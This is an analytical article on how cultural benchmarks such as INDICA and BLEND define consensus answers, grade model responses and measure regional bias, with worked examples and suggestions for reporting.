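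However, multiplying the groups' agreement rates can favor an uneven result when the groups differ in size. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group of 70 people and a group of 30, with 60 of the 100 agreeing. If 60% of each group agrees, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the added votes. If everyone in the small group agrees but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the product rises to 0.43, while the lowest agreement rate falls from 60% to 43%. INDICA avoids this problem because its groups are the same size, but a builder who can recruit more people in some regions than in others may face it.

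Both scores also depend on how the builder divides people into groups. Polis forms its groups from the votes, so they differ from each other more than random groups would. A benchmark's regions are fixed in advance, and people within a region may still be divided by religion or class. Blair and colleagues suggest dividing people by their answers to every other item. To score "serving older people first", a builder would divide the annotators into those who say people take off their shoes and those who don't. All 20 in the first group say yes to the item being scored, but only two of the five in the second group do. The builder would repeat this for drinks and equal pay, then average the results. An answer scores well if people who otherwise disagree share it, even when nobody has recorded what divides them. In tests on French election data and Polis votes, Blair and colleagues found that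 their scores were more robust than Polis's own method when many votes were missing.

These scores work best when everyone votes on the same statements. For open answers like INDICA's, a builder would need the second round described earlier, in which annotators from every region vote on all the answers collected in the first.

### Finding people who share many answers

All these measures score one question at a time. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, also measured the share of people, p, who agree with each other on a given share of claims, q. For example, if 30% of people give the same responses to the same 40% of claims, p is 30% when q is 40%. If nearly everyone agreed about nearly everything, p would be close to 100% even at a high q.

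*Commonsensicality*, an account from the researchers' laboratory, CSSLab at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study in which 2,046 participants each judged 50 claims drawn at random from a set of 4,407. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would. Two people's responses matched only if they gave the same answer to both questions.

To find the largest group that agreed on a given share of the claims, Whiting and Watts needed everyone's response to every claim, about nine million in total. They had 102,300, so they used a statistical model to predict the other 99%. They then searched for groups using a sample of 50 claims. Liu (2024) reports in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the paper, that about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the claims and almost nobody agreed on half. Whiting and Watts thought even these figures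 were probably too high, partly because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university's business school, that each person's idea of common sense may be unique. But the figures are compatible with a good deal of agreement on individual claims. A quarter of 50 claims is 12 or 13. If 82% of people gave the same response to each claim, independently of their other responses, about 8% would give it on all 12 or 13. Even if 90% agreed on each claim, only 7% would agree on a given set of 25. (The search chooses whichever claims produce the largest group, so real agreement on a typical claim could be lower than these calculations suggest.)

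We can apply the same method to the invented table if we assume that, in each region, the annotator who says no about drinks is also one of the two who say no about equal pay. The largest group whose members all give the same answers has 22 people for one practice, 20 for two, 16 for three and 12 for all four. So 80% of the annotators agree on half of the practices (shoes and serving older people first), but none of those 20 people live in Region E.

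A builder could require the group to include at least four people from every region. Only drinks would then qualify, as under the strict test, and no pair of practices would. With more questions, this requirement is much harder to meet than the strict test, because the same four people in each region would have to agree on every question, whereas the strict test allows a different person to dissent each time.

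The common-sense study found little variation between demographic groups, but it didn't compare regions, and its participants were all workers on one online platform, judging claims in English. Participants agreed most on plain factual claims about the physical world, so the results may not apply to customs.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) used the same data to test 35 models. It scored each claim on consensus, which runs from 0 for an even split to 100% for unanimity, and awareness, the share of people who correctly predicted the majority's view. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 expected most others to agree. Consensus was 2 × (19/22 − 1/2) = 73%, and awareness was 21/22 = 95%. The overall score is the square root of their product, here 83%.

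The researchers first treated each model as one more survey participant and measured how often it agreed with the majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's view. The best model scored higher than 64.5% of the people, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Many of the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, were old, so these rankings are a poor guide to current ones. Some majorities were also slim. For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", and Claude 3 Opus lost credit for siding with the other nine.

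They then treated each model as a whole population, using its probability of answering yes as the share of people who would say yes. The resulting scores for the claims correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at best, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The models were further from the human results than this comparison suggests, because each half had only about 12 people per claim, which adds noise to both sets of scores. By a standard correction, a model that perfectly predicted the wider population's views would correlate with the full sample at about 0.87. Builders therefore couldn't have relied on any of these models to identify shared answers.

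## Choosing a criterion and scoring models against it

The right criterion depends on what a builder wants to learn about a model. INDICA's answers yield three sets, each suited to a different purpose.

| Set | What it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,630 regional answers, each with consensus in one region | Whether a model knows the customs of a named region | 260 of them belong to questions on which all five regions agree |
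| 52 questions with universal agreement | Whether a model knows customs that all five regions share | Too few for a precise score, and 12 of them concern traffic |
| 79 questions with at least three different regional answers | Which region's customs a model treats as typical of India | No option is correct for India as a whole |

Madhusudan and colleagues tested models on the first and third sets but report no separate score for the 52 shared questions. That score would help to interpret the regional one, because a model can answer the shared questions without knowing how the regions differ. Each appears five times among the 1,630, once per region. If a model did much better on those 260 items than on the other 1,370, it would probably know India's common customs better than its regional ones. The score on the shared questions would be a rough estimate, since a score of 50% on 52 questions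 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Scores on regional questions

To test regional knowledge, Madhusudan and colleagues added the region's name to each question and asked eight models to answer in one brief sentence. They ran every question 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the roughly 390,000 answers against the gold answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. The last three columns show the overall score if a partly correct answer earns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points.

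| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% | 38.9% | 52.4% | 65.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% | 36.7% | 51.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% | 39.3% | 51.6% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% | 36.0% | 51.1% | 66.1% |
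| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% | 36.7% | 50.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% | 37.5% | 50.3% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 49.5% | 63.4% |

The models were fully correct on 13.4% to 20.9% of the questions and wrong on 10.6% to 17.8%. Most answers were partly correct, so the scores depend largely on how much credit a partly correct answer gets.

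The weight also determines the ranking. As it goes from 0.3 to 0.7, Gemini rises from seventh to second and Llama falls from fourth to last. The paper describes the rankings as stable across the three weights, but only the narrow spread of scores is stable. Qwen gives more fully correct answers than any other model, and also more incorrect ones. The overall scores differ by at most 3.1 points at the standard weight, which is too little to say which model knows India best.

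Gemini's grading adds further uncertainty. Two people also graded 200 of the answers, agreeing with each other on 97% and with Gemini on 87% to 88%. Those answers came only from Qwen and Gemini, so the check doesn't measure how reliably Gemini graded the other six models. Gemini also graded its own answers, but it doesn't seem to have favored itself when giving full marks, since it had the lowest share of them.

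Scores varied more by subject than by region. Models were fully correct on 20% to 32% of traffic questions but only 5% to 13% of those about clothing and ornaments. Scores differed by about three to five points between regions, which Madhusudan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models know every region equally superficially. However, each region was scored on a different set of questions, because each has its own gold answers. Comparing regions on only the 132 questions with a gold answer in every region would be fairer.

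### What the gold answer leaves out

A gold answer contains only what at least four of five annotators said. The grader's instructions are to mark an answer as partly correct if it includes anything beyond the gold answer, even if the addition is accurate. For example, one gold answer is that students stay in the same classroom while teachers rotate. A model that gave this answer but added that students in some secondary schools move for specialized subjects received half credit.

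The threshold and this grading rule interact. Suppose all five annotators in a region say that people give clothes to new parents, three also mention jewelry, and two also mention cash.

| Model's answer | Four votes needed (gold: clothes) | Three votes needed (gold: clothes and jewelry) | Two votes needed (gold: clothes, jewelry and cash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clothes and jewelry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
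| Clothes, jewelry and cash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Jewelry | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under a four-vote threshold, the model that describes the region most fully gets half the credit of the one that names only clothes, even though two or three of the five local people would have given the fuller answer.

Marking answers down for extra content seems to affect a large share of INDICA's scores. Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The only fault in 89 of them was extra content, while ten both added and omitted content and one only omitted it. If the same proportion holds for all the model's partly correct answers, those with only extra content make up 67% of all its answers. Counting them as correct would then raise its score from 14% to 81%.

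That would be too generous, because some additions are wrong or irrelevant. When asked which colors people in West India avoid on religious holidays, Claude added new-moon days, mourning periods and particular weekdays, while the gold answer was only that people avoid black on auspicious holidays. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models elaborate from a generic cultural template instead of using regional knowledge. That may be true of this answer, but they don't report how many of the 89 answers contained accurate additions.

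The builders could check this using the annotators' original responses. If three of five annotators in the West had mentioned a custom, its addition by a model would reflect regional knowledge. If nobody had mentioned it, the addition would be more suspect. The builders could publish the share of answers that include the gold answer and the share that add something no annotator said, so that readers can distinguish models that miss the gold answer from those that give it but add unsupported material.

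### Which region models choose by default

Madhusudan and colleagues asked the 79 questions with at least three different regional answers without naming a region, and offered the regional answers as options. They again ran each question 30 times, with the options in random order. A model that keeps choosing the North's answers would seem to treat northern customs as typical of India.

The options for the question about gifts for new parents are jewelry (North), bangles (South), clothes (East and West) and sweets (Central India). If a model chooses jewelry, the North gets one point. If it chooses clothes, the East and West get half a point each.

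The expected rate is what a model would produce by choosing at random. With *n* options, a region that shares its option with others, making *k* regions in all, should receive on average

(1/*n*) × (1/*k*)

points per question. For the gift question, that is 1/4 for the North, the South and Central India, and 1/8 each for the East and West. Adding these figures over all the questions gives each region's expected total, which comes to roughly a fifth of the points.

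| Region | Average share of choices | Approximate expected share | Ratio of actual to expected | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 26.9% | 20% | 1.37 | 1.25 to 1.46 |
| North | 23.7% | 20% | 1.21 | 1.14 to 1.32 |
| South | 18.5% | 21% | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| East | 15.2% | 19% | 0.82 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| West | 15.0% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.86 |

All eight models chose answers from Central and North India more often than expected. The paper's abstract gives the excess as 30–40% for both regions, but that range fits only Central India. The excess for North India averaged 21%, and only Qwen's exceeded 30%.

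The evidence for a preference is also weaker than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest. The statistical test treats 30 runs of 79 questions as 2,370 independent choices, but a model may well choose the same option nearly every time, so that later runs add little information. If models always repeated their choices, the test statistics would be 30 times smaller, between 2.7 and 7.0 instead of between 81 and 209, and none would reach the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The correct values are somewhere between these two ranges. Central India's excess is about six questions out of 79, so a different selection of questions could change it considerably. The eight models' results are not independent of each other either, because the models answered the same questions and were probably trained on much of the same text.

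Random choice is also a questionable standard. Models are prompted for the most appropriate answer about "Indian cultural practices", and an accurate model might reasonably choose whatever most Indians do. Choosing the Central answer isn't a mistake if it is also the most common one nationally. A better baseline would weight each region's answer by the region's population.

Simplifying the options can also shift credit between regions. Central India's gold answer to the gift question is "jewelry & sweets", but the option for it in the paper's example is only "sweets". A model that chooses jewelry earns credit only for the North, although at least four of the five Central annotators also mentioned jewelry.

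Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that models favor these regions because more text is online in Hindi than in other Indian languages, because models process some of those languages less efficiently, and because Bollywood shapes the image of India. They don't test these explanations. The Bollywood explanation fits poorly because the industry is based in Mumbai, in the West, and the models chose that region's answers least often relative to expectation.

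### Newer models

Seven of the eight models date from 2025 and Llama 3.3 from 2024. Nobody seems to have published INDICA results for their successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

Related benchmarks offer only indirect evidence. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian cultural knowledge. These are small models, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tested six models on facts about India, such as history and law, and scored them in three ways. Which of two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini, ranked higher depended on the scoring method.

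Scores on the extended version of BLEND from Ousidhoum and colleagues depend heavily on the answer format. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% when writing short answers and 92.7% when choosing from four options. The two averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but that is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap. The best short-answer system from a competing team used the newer GPT-5.2-chat and could look up regional information, yet it also averaged 59.5%. Perhaps it had no better information about everyday customs than GPT-4.1, or perhaps the strict answer matching hid an improvement.

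### Questions without consensus

Nearly half of the question-region pairs in INDICA have no gold answer. A benchmark builder can discard such questions, keep them only for the regions where annotators reach consensus, accept every answer annotators gave, or keep the full distribution of answers.

BLEND provides real data for comparing these choices. Myung and colleagues asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions and let each annotator give up to three answers. The published dataset lists every answer with its number of votes. When asked what street food people like, Mexican annotators gave tacos five votes and Azerbaijani annotators gave döner kebab five. In Britain, no food got more than two votes. In Greece, pita gyro got three, and souvlaki and pizza got one each.

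| Treatment, with a threshold of four votes | Groups for which the question remains | Correct answers for Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unless every group has consensus | 0 of 16 | none |
| Keep one key per group | 8 of 16 | none |
| Accept every answer | 16 of 16 | pita gyro, souvlaki and pizza |
| Keep the distribution | 16 of 16 | 60% pita gyro, 20% souvlaki, 20% pizza |

Discarding disputed questions works best when each question should have one correct answer. *UrduMMLU* (2026) collected 17,565 questions from exams in Urdu and dropped 3,106, including 1,611 because annotators disagreed on the answer. Disagreement about an exam question often means that the question is faulty or the official answer is doubtful. The 14,459 questions that remain are plenty. Discarding works less well for questions about customs, because it removes the subjects on which people's habits vary. If INDICA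 had dropped every question that lacked consensus in any region, it would have kept 660 regional answers instead of 1,630.

A separate key for each region keeps those other 970 answers, and each answer is still easy to check. This is the best choice for testing regional knowledge. The main drawback is that each region ends up with a different set of questions, so a builder who wants to rank regions has to use only the questions they share.

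The best case for accepting every answer is souvlaki, a classic Greek street food that deserves credit even though only one of the five annotators named it. But the same rule gives full credit for pizza, and the votes give no basis for treating the two differently. Accepting every answer also makes a question easier where people's answers vary more, so a model can match any of three answers for Greece but only one for Azerbaijan.

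Differences in how varied the accepted answers are could distort comparisons between countries. Myung and colleagues found that models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Variety in the accepted answers is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could explain one of a few points. For BLEND's multiple-choice questions, they accepted only the most popular answer and dropped questions where every answer had one vote. They also left a short-answer question out of a country's score if three or more annotators didn't know the answer, which sensibly separates ignorance of a custom from variety in it.

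The full distribution of annotators' answers preserves the most information. Pothugunta and Lalor found that in several subjects, models gave the same typical answer as people but varied much less. Comparing distributions can reveal this problem, whereas such a model looks perfect when scored against a single gold answer. INDICA already has 30 answers from each model to each question, and their distribution could be compared with the annotators'.

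However, five annotators are too few for this. Suppose 60% of a region gives clothes and 40% gives money, and a model reproduces that split exactly. The shares among five randomly chosen annotators would still differ from the model's by 17 percentage points on average. With 50 annotators, the average difference would be 5 or 6 points.

Users may not want a matching distribution either. Someone who asks what to give new parents is badly served by a model that says "money" in four conversations out of ten and "clothes" in the rest. A better answer is that most people give clothes and some give money. INDICA's grader would mark that answer as only partly correct if the gold answer was "clothes".

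### Disagreement and checkable answers

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that disagreement is a basic part of cultural life and that benchmarks are wrong to treat it as noise. They praise the FLEAD project, which models each annotator's judgments separately. This can show, for example, that religious groups interpret an offense differently, which a majority vote would hide.

Judging whether a model's answer is right becomes harder as the range of acceptable answers grows. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used language models to grade answers to riddles from many communities. The graders rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labeled correct, and 25% to 29% of those that people considered valid but different from the expected answer. A benchmark builder who wants to accept alternatives should therefore list them in the answer key instead of relying on a grader to recognize them.

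These aims conflict less if the builder records every vote and chooses the scoring rule later. The main score can use one answer key per region. Questions without consensus can form a separate test of whether a model's answers reflect that a custom varies. A good answer about Britain's street food would mention several popular choices without presenting one as the national favorite.

The builder should first remove questions that failed for other reasons. Altinisik and colleagues studied the 50 responses on which their annotators' ratings differed most. They set aside the few in which a rating contradicted the annotator's own explanation, and sorted the recurring causes of disagreement in the rest into seven patterns. They could do this because they had asked annotators to explain their ratings, which INDICA's builders did not do. *Macaron* uses a simpler approach, in which a question goes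 to further review when verifiers disagree, and the builders revise it if most verifiers find it wrong or ambiguous.

For ScopeBench, Liang and colleagues released all three votes on each norm, flagged the 85 norms with a two-to-one split, and added labels that reflect the share of votes, so a norm with two votes for "universal" and one for "specific" counts as two-thirds universal. But the release omits any norms dropped for failing the vote, which would show the most about where people disagree.

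Releasing everything may let models learn the answers in training. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect this happened with BLEND, which had been public since 2024. Some systems got perfect scores on its older questions about China, so the main results cover only newly collected data. A builder could publish all the votes for most questions and keep the other questions private as a check.

### What to report

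Readers need the following details to interpret a regional benchmark or recalculate its results. The right-hand column gives INDICA's entries.

| Item | What to state | INDICA |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per region | Number, recruitment method, residence rule and relevant background | Five, through Prolific, with more than half their life in the region; no breakdown by state, religion or age |
| Threshold | Votes needed, and the votes each gold answer received | Four of five; the dataset as described has no vote counts |
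| Matching rule | When two answers count as the same, within and between regions | Within a region, any shared concept; between regions, exactly the same practice |
| Base | The number of questions behind every percentage | 39.4% of 132 questions, equal to 8.5% of the 611 asked |
| Questions lost at each step | The count after each filter | 611 asked, 515 with a gold answer in at least one region, 132 with one in all five, 52 with universal agreement |
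| Grading | Who or what grades, how additions count, and how often people agree with the grader | Gemini 3 Flash; accurate additions reduce credit; 87% to 88% agreement with people |
| Raw answers | Every response, with an anonymous number for each annotator | The dataset as described has gold answers and agreement labels only |
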